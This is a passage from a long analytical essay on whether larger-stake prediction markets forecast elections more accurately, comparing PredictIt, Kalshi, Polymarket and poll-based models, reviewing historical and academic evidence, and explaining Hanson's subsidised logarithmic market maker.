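Crane and Strumpf made a fairer comparison, using the same contests on the same days. They averaged daily Brier scores from 7 October to 5 November. In the national race, Polymarket scored 0.166, Betfair 0.176, a group of British bookmakers 0.179 and Kalshi 0.185. PredictIt did worse, at 0.219, but better than the three best-known poll-based forecasting models. Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin scored 0.241, and FiveThirtyEight and The Economist both scored 0.252.

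Kalshi listed the presidential contest in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and five congressional districts that choose their own electors. It also listed 19 Senate races, nine governor's races and, from 31 October, 24 House districts. Only four of PredictIt's state-level contracts overlap with the battlegrounds and Senate races in the study.

| Contest | PredictIt | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
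| Presidency, national | 0.219 | 0.185 | 0.166 |
| Presidency, Georgia | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.108 |
| Presidency, Wisconsin | 0.261 | 0.245 | 0.229 |
| Senate, Arizona and Ohio together | 0.119 | 0.117 | Not given for this pair |

PredictIt and Kalshi had nearly the same scores in the states. The difference in their scores is equivalent to a steady price gap of about one cent in Georgia and about a cent and a half in Wisconsin, compared with about four cents in the national race. The near tie in the Senate races is more informative, because Democrats won Arizona and Republicans won Ohio. An exchange that leaned towards one party would have scored better in one race and worse in the other, but PredictIt scored almost the same as Kalshi.

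Critics of caps could argue that an $850 limit does the most harm in the national race, where informed traders want to stake the most. This is plausible and fits the pattern in the table. But PredictIt also charged high fees, and the national race is the contest where the ranking depends most on who happened to win.

### What one result can settle

Trump won, so the exchange with the highest price for Trump was bound to score best. The next table shows how the exchanges would have ranked if Harris had won at the same prices.

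| Forecaster | Average chance given to Trump | Actual score | Approximate score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 60% | 0.166 | 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 57% | 0.185 | 0.32 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Models based on polls | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | 0.25–0.26 |

The last column is approximate because it uses the square of the average price and leaves out daily movements. The same shortcut for a Trump win gives 0.16, 0.18 and 0.22 for the three exchanges, so it is close enough for this purpose. If Harris had won, the models would have ranked first and Polymarket last, and people might now be citing the election as proof that caps work.

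Polymarket's 60% is, on average, a better forecast than PredictIt's 53% only if Trump's real chance of winning was above 56.5%, the midpoint between them. His victory is slight evidence that it was. Someone who thought before the election that the two figures were equally likely to be correct should, after Trump won, put the chance that Polymarket was right at 0.60/(0.60 + 0.53), or about 53%. If 60% were the true figure, it would take about 300 independent elections at these prices, on average, for the results to favour it over 53% by 20 to one.

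The seven battleground states add much less evidence than seven independent elections would. Polymarket had the best score in six of them, and Kalshi beat The Economist and FiveThirtyEight in all seven, but Trump won every one. *The Comovement of Voter Preferences* models how opinion moves together across states and finds that two common factors account for the vast majority of the variation. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Polymarket was superior to polls, particularly in the swing states, but it relies on the same single election night.

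Crane and Strumpf's second test, based on profit, has the same weakness. They imagined a trader who trusted one forecaster and bought one Kalshi contract each day, on whichever side was too cheap by that forecaster's estimate. In the national race, following PredictIt would have lost 85 cents of every dollar staked, and following The Economist would have lost everything. Both strategies bought Harris on almost every day of the month, so they repeated one bet. If Harris had won, the trader following PredictIt would have roughly doubled their money. In the two Senate races, the same strategy made 2 cents per dollar.

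Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, estimated Trump's chances from the prices of S&P 500 options, which investors use to insure against large moves in the share index. By this benchmark, poll-based models put his chances too low and prediction markets tended to put them too high. If that is right, PredictIt, which fell between the two groups, looks more accurate than its Brier score suggests. But deriving an election probability from option prices requires several assumptions about how each result would affect the stock market, and these are at least as open to dispute as a Polymarket price.

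Crane and Strumpf present the accuracy figures as background to their work on traders, so their case doesn't depend on the national score. They also acknowledge that the exchanges' prices weren't independent forecasts. The national result fits their view that the cap kept profit-seeking traders from setting PredictIt's price, but it fits almost as well with the explanation that prices on the uncapped exchanges leaned towards Trump and he happened to win.

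### Prices that moved apart

Clinton told DL News that the paper "was not really about accuracy at all". He was more concerned that exchanges priced the same event differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders on all the exchanges were responding to the same political news, prices should have moved together. He concluded that much of the movement came from traders reacting to one another.

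This evidence complements the Brier scores because it doesn't depend on who won. It is also directly relevant to whether large sums correct pricing errors, because a lasting price difference between exchanges should attract anyone who can trade on both.

Traders could profit less from the differences in average price than it appears. At the averages in the table, a trader could have bought Trump on PredictIt for 53 cents and Harris on Polymarket for 40, and collected $1 whoever won, for a profit of 7 cents before fees. If Trump won, PredictIt's 10% fee on winnings would have taken 4.7 cents, and its 5% withdrawal fee would have turned the rest into a loss. A trader who left the money in the PredictIt account could have bought about 1,600 pairs before reaching the site's $850 cap, for a guaranteed profit of about $37. The true gap was probably smaller, since Crane and Strumpf scaled PredictIt's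 prices down to add up to 100%.

Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket differed by 2.4 cents on average. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, but Kalshi's fee formula gives about 1.7 cents on a contract at that price, which leaves less than a cent of profit. Polymarket was also officially closed to Americans. These gaps therefore show that millions of dollars on each exchange weren't enough to produce a single price, but not that traders were ignoring easy profits.

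Good Authority reports that Harris and Trump contracts did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election. According to Nechepurenko, this means the total differed from $1 on at least one major exchange. PredictIt's fees make totals above $1 normal there, so PredictIt alone could account for many of those days.

It is harder to explain away the timing of arbitrage opportunities, which peaked in the last two weeks, when the markets had the most money and attention. This matches PredictIt's records from 2016, in which price totals were further from $1 on busier days.

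Clinton and Huang also found that 58% of Polymarket's national presidential contracts had negative serial correlation, meaning that a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. DL News calls this a textbook sign of noise trading and overreaction. But if the figure includes correlations too small to distinguish from zero, about half would be negative by chance, and 58% is only a modest excess. A more telling result is that the national presidential market was less efficient by these tests than the niche markets, even though it attracted by far the most money.

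Some of the other evidence is weaker. Contracts on Democrats winning by 6% to 7% and on Republicans winning by 6% to 7% should both rise if traders decide that a very close result has become less likely, yet DL News treats it as a mistake that they sometimes rose together. The low correlation between exchanges may also reflect delay. Nechepurenko cites work by Ng and colleagues showing that Polymarket's prices predicted Kalshi's later prices, but not the reverse. If Kalshi's prices follow Polymarket's a day late, their same-day changes will look unrelated even though both eventually respond to the same news. That could explain why Crane and Strumpf saw the two price levels track each other closely.

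Prices can fluctuate and still be reasonable forecasts. A move from 58 cents to 61 and back is inefficient, but it barely changes the contract's Brier score. Clinton and Huang's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that large markets quickly absorb all available information than against the claim that they forecast better than small ones.

### Busy and quiet contracts on Kalshi

Comparing PredictIt with Polymarket mixes the effects of caps, fees, currency, nationality and choice of contracts. Most of these differences disappear when contracts are compared within Kalshi, where they all traded under the same rules. Some contracts are harder to price than others, so it helps to compare Kalshi's score with that of a model forecasting the same contests on the same days.

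| Contests | Spent on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 states and districts | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 | No forecast in the study |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | No forecast in the study |

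Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the models' forecasts in each group of contests that attracted $10 million or more, but less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in both groups that attracted less. In the House districts, Kalshi's Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 earned by giving every candidate an even chance. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts there would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees.

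The top two rows depend on Trump's victory, so the comparison between the Senate and the House is better evidence. Both parties won competitive Senate races, with Democrats winning in Michigan and Wisconsin. Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight by only 0.004 in the Senate, and FiveThirtyEight was slightly ahead on the profit test, gaining 5 cents per dollar. Kalshi and the model were therefore about equally good in the Senate, where the average contract drew about $530,000, but the model was clearly better in the House, where the average contract drew less than $10,000.

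FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi in 20 of the 24 districts. A result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries if the two were equally good and the districts were independent, but the districts shared a national swing, and traders may have made the same mistake in many of them. The contracts had also existed for only six days. Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of a thin market from one bad week.

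Low volume doesn't prove that a market is thin, either, but in new contracts with $10,000 in them, the two probably went together.

The problem may not have been unique to Kalshi. Polymarket listed 16 of the same districts and did slightly worse on them, scoring 0.229 to Kalshi's 0.223 on the days both had prices. The millions of dollars in Polymarket's presidential market evidently didn't make its House prices any better.

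The contract on control of the House fits the pattern less well. It drew almost as much money as an average Senate race, yet Kalshi's prices were still less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. This was a single event, however, and the probabilities differed only slightly. Kalshi typically gave Republicans, who kept the House, about a 49% chance, and FiveThirtyEight gave them about 52%.

FiveThirtyEight published its House forecasts for free, so traders didn't have to pay for research to correct these prices. But they had to know that the model was better than the market in House races, which wasn't obvious in advance. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight on the presidency lost 92 cents per dollar. The reward for correcting House prices was also modest. A trader who put $500 on FiveThirtyEight's side in each district would have staked $12,000 and made about $7,000 if their orders hadn't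 moved the price, though they probably would have in markets that small.

Clinton and Huang could answer that House districts differ from Senate races in more than the amount of money bet. House districts have fewer polls, and newspapers cover their candidates less. Comparing Kalshi with a model accounts for how hard the races are to predict, but scarce polls may hurt a model's forecasts less than they hurt bettors', however much the bettors stake.

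### Models that beat Polymarket

*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on Polymarket over a longer period. It compared Polymarket's prices with forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, The Economist and Silver Bulletin between early August and election day, for the presidency, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. The researchers chose Polymarket because no other exchange had listed such a wide range of contests for the whole period.

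They object to average daily Brier scores because a forecast can improve its score through an error. Suppose a model raises its estimate of a candidate's chances from 50% to 60% for two weeks without justification, then returns to 50%, while the market stays at 50 cents. If the candidate wins, the model's score on those days is 0.16, which is better than the market's 0.25 because lower Brier scores are better.

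Something similar happened in Silver Bulletin's forecast after the Democratic convention in August. The model lowered Harris's numbers to offset an expected temporary boost in the polls. No boost came, so Trump's chances rose for two weeks and then drifted back.

Sethi and colleagues instead measured how much a trader would make by believing each model. In an earlier version of the test, Sethi, Seager and Cai (2024) had the trader adjust the portfolio whenever the forecast or the market price changed. In the example above, the trader would buy at 50 cents when the model's forecast rose, sell at 50 cents when it fell back, and make nothing from the error. Crane and Strumpf's simpler trader buys a contract every day and is paid according to the final result, so it would still have profited from a drift towards the eventual winner.

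By this test, all three models did worse than Polymarket on the presidency, but some did convincingly better in less visible races, which Barnard College (2025), where Sethi teaches, describes as smaller races with fewer participants. The models ranked the same under a wide range of assumptions about how much risk the trader would accept.

This agrees with Kalshi's House results but comes from a different exchange, a different test and three months of prices. The two studies aren't fully independent, since they cover the same election and share at least one model. Andrew Gelman, who helped build The Economist's forecast, wrote in a 2025 blog post on the study that one national election gives a sample size of one, however long the daily series. He also thought his team would have done better in the test if it had adopted a colleague's proposals for the model, so one design decision could have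 changed the ranking.

Gelman also suggested that markets and models might have different strengths. Traders could respond to the possibility that Joe Biden would withdraw, which the models could not represent. Models are better at combining a new poll with older ones from other states and pollsters. On this account, markets did well on the presidency partly because that race had so much unusual news, and models did well in House races because forecasting them mostly means combining scattered figures.

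Sethi gave some support to this view on a podcast with Elliott Morris, who used to run FiveThirtyEight's model. According to a summary of the conversation on Morris's website, Strength In Numbers, markets can't forecast very accurately when information is sparse. If sparse information is the problem, larger stakes will help only when they are large enough to pay for more polls or to make trading on a good model worth someone's time. Such a model already existed for the House districts on Kalshi, but a trader using it could win less than $10,000 on the average contract.

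## Market size and accuracy in other elections

The 2024 results all come from one election, in which a single national swing decided most contests. Other elections and other kinds of contract offer a broader test of whether large markets forecast better than small ones. The comparison is difficult because people bet most on famous or close events. A large market may have bigger errors because its outcome is harder to predict, or because a famous event attracts careless bettors. In either case, public interest would explain both the market's size and its errors.

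### Wall Street's election betting

For about half a century, New Yorkers could bet any amount on a presidential election. They bet in the big hotels or through betting commissioners in the financial district, according to KUNC's *The Strange History of Betting on Elections* (2015). Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that bettors staked over $165 million, in 2002 dollars, on one election, according to a summary of their research reproduced in Good Authority's *Political Markets, 1868-1940* (2008). KUNC (2012) gives the record as $211 million in 2012 dollars, about the same sum after inflation, and dates it to the 1916 race between Woodrow Wilson and Charles Evans Hughes.

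In the 15 presidential elections from 1884 to 1940, the betting favourite clearly failed only once, when Wilson won in 1916. That election also attracted the most money. The race was extremely close, which made it both exciting to bet on and hard to predict, so the result doesn't show that the extra money made the market less accurate.

According to *Harding "Odds" Break All Records*, a newspaper report from October 1920, Wall Street's favourite had lost in three of the 12 election years with recorded betting. That is more losses than Rhode and Strumpf count, probably because they look for clear favourites who lost, while the newspaper seems to have included narrow favourites too.

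The number of favourites that won is weak evidence of accuracy. If every favourite had an 80% chance, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that at least 14 of the 15 won. Crane and Strumpf mention better evidence from Rhode and Strumpf, who found that the odds roughly matched how often candidates won, and that candidates with shorter odds won by larger margins, in local races as well as national ones. Bettors did this before scientific polling began in 1935.

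Smaller cities had their own betting markets, with odds that stayed in line with New York's. A small market can be as accurate as a large one if its traders can see the large one's prices and bet on any difference. Its accuracy then isn't independent evidence that small markets work.

### Eighty bettors from 1900

Newspapers printed the names and stakes of large bettors, so Crane and Strumpf could look up 80 bettors from the 1900 election in that year's census. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of New York City's men. Their median age was 41. Some of the reported bets were for $10,000, or roughly $400,000 in 2026 dollars.

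Crane and Strumpf conclude that people with capital and a financial reason to use it carefully set the prices. The census is better evidence that the bettors had capital than that they had a reason to use it carefully. It shows that they worked in finance, but not whether they knew more about the election than other people or backed the candidate they preferred. The newspapers named the most prominent bettors, so the sample also leaves out anyone who staked a few dollars.

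At least some of the large bettors were partisans, including Richard Croker, who ran Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party's organisation in New York. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes party operatives who bet openly and whose opponents accused them of trying to improve their candidates' odds. In *Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (2004), Rhode and Strumpf judged the market fairly efficient despite such attempts.

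The 1900 election is also an easy test because William McKinley won decisively, but it shows that a market dominated by rich men in one industry could pick an obvious winner.

People without money to risk could bet on forfeits, such as pushing the winner down Broadway in a wheelbarrow, rolling a peanut up a hill or eating a crow. Crane and Strumpf found that these bettors came largely from groups missing from the money market. Some of the partisan enthusiasm that would now go into one-contract trades on Kalshi therefore did not affect the odds. Bets of a few dollars would hardly have changed the odds anyway, because they were so small beside a $10,000 bet.

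### Is there a lasting party bias?

If partisans regularly set prices, contracts on one side's candidates should lose money over many elections. Eric Zitzewitz tested this in *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (2026), using returns from 1880 to 2025. According to Crane and Strumpf, he found no evidence that contracts on either left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced.

The return on a contract is its payout minus its price. If Republican contracts cost 55 cents on average but won only half the time, someone who bought one in every race would lose an average of 5 cents per contract. A loss that small is hard to detect. For contracts priced near 50 cents, the average return over the 37 presidential elections from 1880 to 2024 has a standard error of about 8 cents from chance alone. State and local races add data, but races held on the same day tend to favor the same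 party. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a large, lasting party bias than against a small one.

An average error of zero can also hide errors in opposite directions. If traders overrated Republicans by 10 points in half the elections and Democrats by 10 points in the rest, buying either party's contracts wouldn't lose money over time, but every price would be wrong. Partisans could produce this pattern if the more enthusiastic side changed between elections. Zitzewitz's data don't identify traders, so they can't show whether partisans were absent or cancelled each other out.

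One example of a bias in a single year is the 2022 midterms, when markets leaned towards a Republican wave that didn't come. Rothschild suspected that PredictIt's cap on bets was to blame, but the cap can explain only the amount by which PredictIt leaned further than uncapped exchanges. Traders everywhere read the same polls and commentary, so a mistake in those sources would have affected prices with or without a cap.

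Other years provide little evidence that the cap tilts PredictIt's prices towards Republicans. Shortly after the 2020 vote, Trump's price on PredictIt was about twice his price on Betfair, though PredictIt's fees explain a good part of that gap. In autumn 2024, however, his price was lower on PredictIt than on the uncapped exchanges. If the cap let Republican enthusiasts set the price, it should have raised Trump's price on PredictIt in both elections.

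### Busy contracts on Tradesports

Elections are too rare to settle whether larger markets are more accurate. Sports matches and stock indexes produce thousands of results a year, and few people have a political reason to bet on them. *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?* (Tetlock, 2007) used sports and stock-index contracts that settled within a day on Tradesports, Intrade's parent site. A program recorded every contract's order book about twice an hour from March 2003 to October 2006.

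A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts cheaply. Tetlock measured liquidity by the spread (the gap between the highest bid and the lowest asking price), the number of contracts on offer near the current price, and the number already traded. He then looked for the favourite-longshot bias by comparing returns on contracts priced above 40 cents on the dollar with returns on cheaper ones. Across all contracts, the expensive ones returned 1.2 cents more.

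The bias was no smaller in liquid markets. Across three measures and two kinds of contract, it was larger in the more liquid half in five of six comparisons. Most of these differences could have been due to chance, but if liquidity did much to correct prices, the bias should usually have been smaller in the more liquid half.

Tetlock also measured how quickly prices moved towards the final result. Simply comparing liquid and illiquid markets would be misleading, because traders who expect news withdraw their offers to avoid losing to someone who hears it first. Markets therefore become less liquid just before prices move, even if low liquidity doesn't make prices move faster.

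To get round this, Tetlock used rule changes that the exchange made between September and November 2004. The exchange cut some fees, allowed smaller price steps and stopped charging people who posted offers and waited. Allowing for other trends, liquidity then rose in the stock-index contracts and fell in the sports ones. Prices began to respond more slowly in the stock-index contracts and faster in the sports ones.

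The estimated effect was large. In the less liquid market, with a four-cent spread, a 55-cent contract that will eventually pay $1 might rise to 60 cents over the next half hour. If the spread were two cents, it would rise less on average. This is better evidence that liquidity itself slowed prices than a comparison of popular and unpopular contracts would be, but it isn't conclusive, because new fees and price steps may also have changed who traded and how often they updated their offers.

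Tetlock attributes this to the many people who posted offers and then failed to withdraw them when news arrived. During a game or trading day, when the last three trades had come within a minute, traders who accepted standing offers earned a little over 1% on average, at the expense of those who had posted them. Before the event, when trading was slow, the people who posted offers gained 0.8% on average in sports and 1.1% in the stock-index contracts. Standing offers therefore limited the effect of random orders on prices when trading was slow, but they also delayed the response of prices to news when trading was fast.

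Traders who posted standing offers also helped to keep long shots overpriced. During games, their offers were on the buying side of 55.6% of trades in sports contracts priced from 20 to 40 cents, but only 43.7% in contracts priced from 60 to 80 cents. Other traders were selling overpriced long shots and buying underpriced favourites, but they had to fill the standing offers before the price could change.

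This complicates the view that people who post offers keep a market accurate. In Iowa they made fewer obvious mistakes than people who accepted offers, and on Kalshi they earn better returns. On Tradesports, how much they improved the price's accuracy depended on whether they were paying attention. A market can be deep because its traders are slow to notice news. Intrade's order book was deep on election night in 2012 because one trader kept bidding for Romney.

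A football match produces news every few minutes, so stale offers do a lot of harm in a football market. In an election market, the largest error may be a wrong belief about the polls that lasts for months. Tetlock's results are therefore most relevant to debates, sudden withdrawals and election night, and less relevant to a price in July.

### Political prices on Kalshi

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares politics with other subjects, using trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The Kalshi data cover 64.7 million trades in about 210,000 contracts. The table shows how actively the typical Kalshi contract traded in each category, and the gap between prices and the share of contracts that paid out. The gap gives more weight to contracts that people traded more.

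| Category | Trades in the median contract | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 127 | 11.7 points |
| Sports | 76 | 0.8 points |
| Weather | 74 | 1.6 points |
| Entertainment | 60 | 2.2 points |
| Finance | 38 | 1.6 points |
| Cryptocurrency | 35 | 0.7 points |

Calibration was by far the worst in the busiest category and best in the quietest. This fits the criticism in Asterisk that election markets misprice events despite being some of the deepest prediction markets.

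But the figure for politics probably overstates the error. Kalshi had only 6,609 political contracts, and many of them depended on the same election. Suppose a tenth of all political trading was on a candidate priced at 60 cents who then won. Those trades could add up to four points to the measured error even if the candidate's true chance of winning was 60%. In sports, this kind of luck averages out over thousands of separate games.

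To describe the direction of the error, Le fits the equation

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the price and P is the share of contracts at that price that paid out. If prices are right, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is above 1 and a is close to 0, prices are too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. For political contracts between two days and a week from closing, b was 1.83. At that slope, and with a at 0, a 70-cent favourite should win about 83% of the time.

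Le then sorted the trades by size. The third and fifth columns of the next table show what a 70-cent price would mean at each slope, again with a set to 0.

| Contracts in the trade | Politics: slope | Politics: chance at 70 cents | Sports: slope | Sports: chance at 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 73% | 1.00 | 70% |
| 2–10 | 1.22 | 74% | 1.01 | 70% |
| 11–100 | 1.37 | 76% | 1.01 | 70% |
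| More than 100 | 1.74 | 81% | 1.01 | 70% |

In politics, large trades took place at less accurate prices than small ones. If large traders were better informed and their orders corrected the price, their trades should have taken place at more accurate prices. Timing doesn't explain the difference, because prices are generally less accurate long before an event, and large political trades usually happened closer to the event than single-contract trades.

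A "large" trade here is one of more than 100 contracts, and 101 contracts at 50 cents each cost about $50. Large trades made up 94% of Kalshi's political volume, so the result separates very small trades from nearly all the rest of the money but doesn't isolate trades by millionaires.

Comparing large and small trades also can't show that large orders distorted prices. Two people who trade the same contract at the same moment pay nearly the same price whatever the size of their orders, so the gap must come mostly from which contracts attracted large trades, and when. In 2024, the largest sums went into contracts on Trump, who was a moderate favourite and won. A few wins by moderate favourites would make prices look too close to 50 cents in the contracts that drew the most money. When Le allowed for contracts on the same event moving together, the estimated gap remained above zero but became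 very uncertain. That adjustment doesn't fully account for a national swing that affects separate state contests.

Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, but the gap between large and small trades was about half as big as on Kalshi and could have been zero. Typical political trades were about the same size on both exchanges, so larger bets on Kalshi don't explain its bigger gap.

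Le suggests that opposing partisans may hold political prices near the middle by betting heavily against each other. Ordinary attitudes to risk could have the same effect without partisanship, as in Gjerstad's model. Neither explanation requires large traders to be less informed than small ones.

### Wide spreads on Polymarket

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, reached a similar conclusion about busy markets using a different method. They collected 1.2 billion trade records from Polymarket's blockchain, dating from November 2022 to April 2026. They then tested whether trading conditions were related to the Brier score in 1,019 settled contracts.

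Contracts with wider spreads had better (lower) Brier scores. The estimate implies that a spread one cent wider went with a score about 0.04 lower, a big difference. If wide spreads indicate neglect, neglected markets seem to have forecast better.

Qin and Yang think wide spreads discourage casual bettors, which leaves specialised questions to people who know the subject, while famous events with narrow spreads attract people who trade on feeling. They don't claim that trading costs themselves improve forecasts. Their explanation is a version of Mowshowitz's argument that big events make prices worse. It is plausible, but they inferred that specialists were trading from the pattern of scores and didn't observe who traded.

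The questions may also have differed in difficulty. A perfectly calibrated market scores 0.25 on average when its price is 50 cents, but about 0.05 when its price is 5 or 95 cents. Qin and Yang controlled for the average price, but only with a straight line, which can't capture that both very low and very high prices go with easy questions. Differences in difficulty could therefore have pushed their estimate either way.

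The other measures give less support to the idea that small markets are better. Neither the number of trades nor Kyle's lambda, the most direct measure of how thin a market is, had a detectable relationship with accuracy. Scores were worse where trading was more one-sided, but that measure was available for only three of the eight categories and varied little within them.

Qin and Yang also tested whether large trades came from informed traders. They looked at the first large trades in each market, defined as at least $100 and larger than 90% of the trades there. These were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. Raising the minimum to $500 lowered the figure to 51.6%. These figures don't measure profit, since someone who buys long shots cheaply can lose most bets and still make money. But the small difference suggests that trade size is a poor guide to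 whether a trader is informed.

Polymarket's prices were accurate overall. Qin and Yang sorted trades into ten price bands and found that buyers in each band gained or lost at most one cent per contract on average. Each trade counts once, so busy contracts dominate this result, which suggests that heavily traded contracts can be priced accurately. However, most of these contracts were on sport and cryptocurrency, where results arrive quickly and partisans are less of a concern.

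A cleaner test of casual traders' effect may come from the fees that Polymarket introduced in early 2026, starting with cryptocurrency in January and reaching politics in March. If careless bets had been making prices less accurate, forecasts should have improved in each category when its fees began. Spreads widened by about 0.8 cents and trading became more one-sided, which would fit casual bettors leaving. Qin and Yang measured the fees' effect on trading conditions but not on accuracy.

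### The 2026 elections

On 11 August 2026, David Crowley beat Francesca Hong by nearly 4,000 votes in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. According to Truthdig's *What Are the Chances*, Polymarket had put Hong's chances at 96% and Kalshi at 95.5%. Polymarket deleted a post from the day before that presented her win as nearly certain.

A single upset can't show that 96% was wrong. Le's results suggest that political favourites are usually underpriced, the opposite of what happened to Hong. The two exchanges' prices may not have been independent forecasts.

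A thin market may explain why the forecast failed. Checking this requires the market's depth on the day before the vote, meaning how much it would have cost to push Hong's price down from 96 cents to, say, 90. The price alone isn't enough, and neither is the contract's total volume. Trading often surges while votes are being counted, so a large total may include a lot of money that arrived after the forecast had failed.

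Doubters would have needed much less money to correct that price than Hong's supporters needed to defend it. Suppose a trader with $10,000 thought Hong had a 10% chance of losing. With No contracts at 4 cents, her stake under the Kelly criterion would be $625, enough to buy 15,625 contracts. Hong's supporters would have had to put up $15,000 to take the other side. Even with an $850 cap, doubters could have had plenty of influence, because $850 buys 21,250 contracts at 4 cents but only about 885 at 96 cents. The price probably stayed high because few traders doubted that Hong would win, or because those who did had little money on the exchanges. A limit on stakes is a much less likely reason.

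The November midterms provide a comparison across many races. A New York Times analysis found that markets were no more accurate than forecasts for most of the race but did better near the end. Most of the money arrives then, as it did on Kalshi in 2024, and so do final polls and early-voting figures, which traders can react to within minutes.

Trading late in a campaign doesn't by itself give markets an advantage. Kalshi's little-traded House contracts in 2024 existed only for the last days of the campaign, and FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were still more accurate. A market may need both large sums and close attention to make good use of late information, and in elections the two nearly always occur together.

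## Markets that replace large stakes with subsidies or play money

Informed traders make money from people who trade badly, and many contracts don't attract enough of them. Anyone who wants a forecast could pay the informed traders directly. Hanson argues in *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch* that a market needs traders with other motives only if the people who want the information expect it for free. He concedes that the information may cost more to produce than anyone will pay.

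### A market maker that can afford to lose

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a way to spend the subsidy. A program offers to trade with anyone at any time, and the sponsor covers its losses, which can't exceed a known limit. The program keeps count of the contracts it has sold on each outcome, q₁ to qₙ, and calculates

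C = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)),

where b is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays whatever their purchase adds to C. The price of outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b)/(exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)),

so the prices always add up to $1.

Suppose a sponsor sets b at $1,000 for a race between two candidates. At the start, C is $1,000 × ln 2, or $693, and a contract on either candidate costs 50 cents. A partisan then buys 619 contracts on the first candidate. This raises C to $1,050, so the partisan pays the $357 difference, and the price of a contract on that candidate rises to 65 cents.

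An informed trader who knows that the race is even can buy 619 contracts on the second candidate for $262, which brings the price back to 50 cents. The trader gains $357 if the second candidate wins and loses $262 if the first one does, for an average gain of about $47. That gain comes from the partisan, because the sponsor has collected $619 from the two of them and owes $619 whoever wins.

The sponsor loses money only if the eventual winner's price ends higher than it started. Someone who moves an outcome's price from p to p′ gains b ln(p′/p) if that outcome occurs. The gains of successive traders add up to b ln(final price/opening price), however many traders there are, and this total is the sponsor's loss. If the winner opens at 50 cents and ends at $1, the sponsor loses $693, the most possible in this market. With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most b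 ln n, which is $2,303 for ten candidates.

The sponsor's choice of b also sets the market's depth. With b at $1,000, raising a price from 52 to 57 cents costs $110, about half as much as in the thin order book in the first section. To match the deep book, where the same move cost $21,200, the sponsor would need a b of about $193,000 and could lose $134,000. A larger b makes it more expensive for partisans to distort the price and for informed traders to correct it. The larger b improves accuracy mainly by raising the reward for correcting the price.

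An order book needs at least two people who disagree, but an automated market maker can trade with a single person. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) presents this as a solution for thin markets, where the market maker's scoring rule works like a payment to one forecaster for an honest estimate.

The rule can also spread one subsidy over many related questions. Separate markets on two even state races would cost the sponsor at most $693 each, or $1,386 in total. For the same maximum, the sponsor could let people trade on all four combinations of results, so someone who knew only how Wisconsin tends to follow Michigan could bet on that. Hanson warns that prices may become too hard to compute when there are many questions.

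### The price of a day's research

A gain of $47 won't pay for much work. If a day's research costs $400, as in the earlier example of Kyle's model, b must be about $8,500 for a trader to break even by correcting a 15-point error. For smaller errors, the subsidy must be much larger.

| Price before and after the correction | Average gain when b is $1,000 | b needed for a gain of $400 | Sponsor's maximum loss |
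|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 50 cents | $47 | $8,500 | $5,900 |
| 60 to 50 cents | $20 | $19,600 | $13,600 |
| 55 to 50 cents | $5 | $79,600 | $55,200 |

Halving the error in a market's price requires roughly four times the subsidy. A sponsor with a few thousand dollars can therefore pay someone to correct a badly biased price, but not to improve one that is already within five percentage points of the true probability.

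Much of the subsidy may go to people who do no research. If the market stays open while officials count the votes, traders can push the winner's price from 50 cents to $1 just by following the news. In the first row, they would collect the full $5,900. A sponsor who wants a forecast before the election should close the market before the count begins.

A subsidy gives people a reason to find information, but they still have to risk their own money to trade on it. With b at $1,000, a trader with $50,000 who follows the logarithmic rule would push the price from 65 cents down to 50.3 cents. A trader with the same information but only $1,000 would stop at 57.6 cents, because going further would put too much of that money at risk.

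*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that paid its users regardless of how well they forecast. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded it from 2011 to 2013. It had about 300 users a month and paid them $3,000 a month, apparently in total, which would be about $10 each.

### Football without money

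Play-money markets are a stricter test of the claim that accuracy requires large stakes, because their traders risk no money. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money market called NewsFutures in the early 2000s, recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that he challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet that real-money markets were more accurate, and that Wolfers staked a bottle of California wine.

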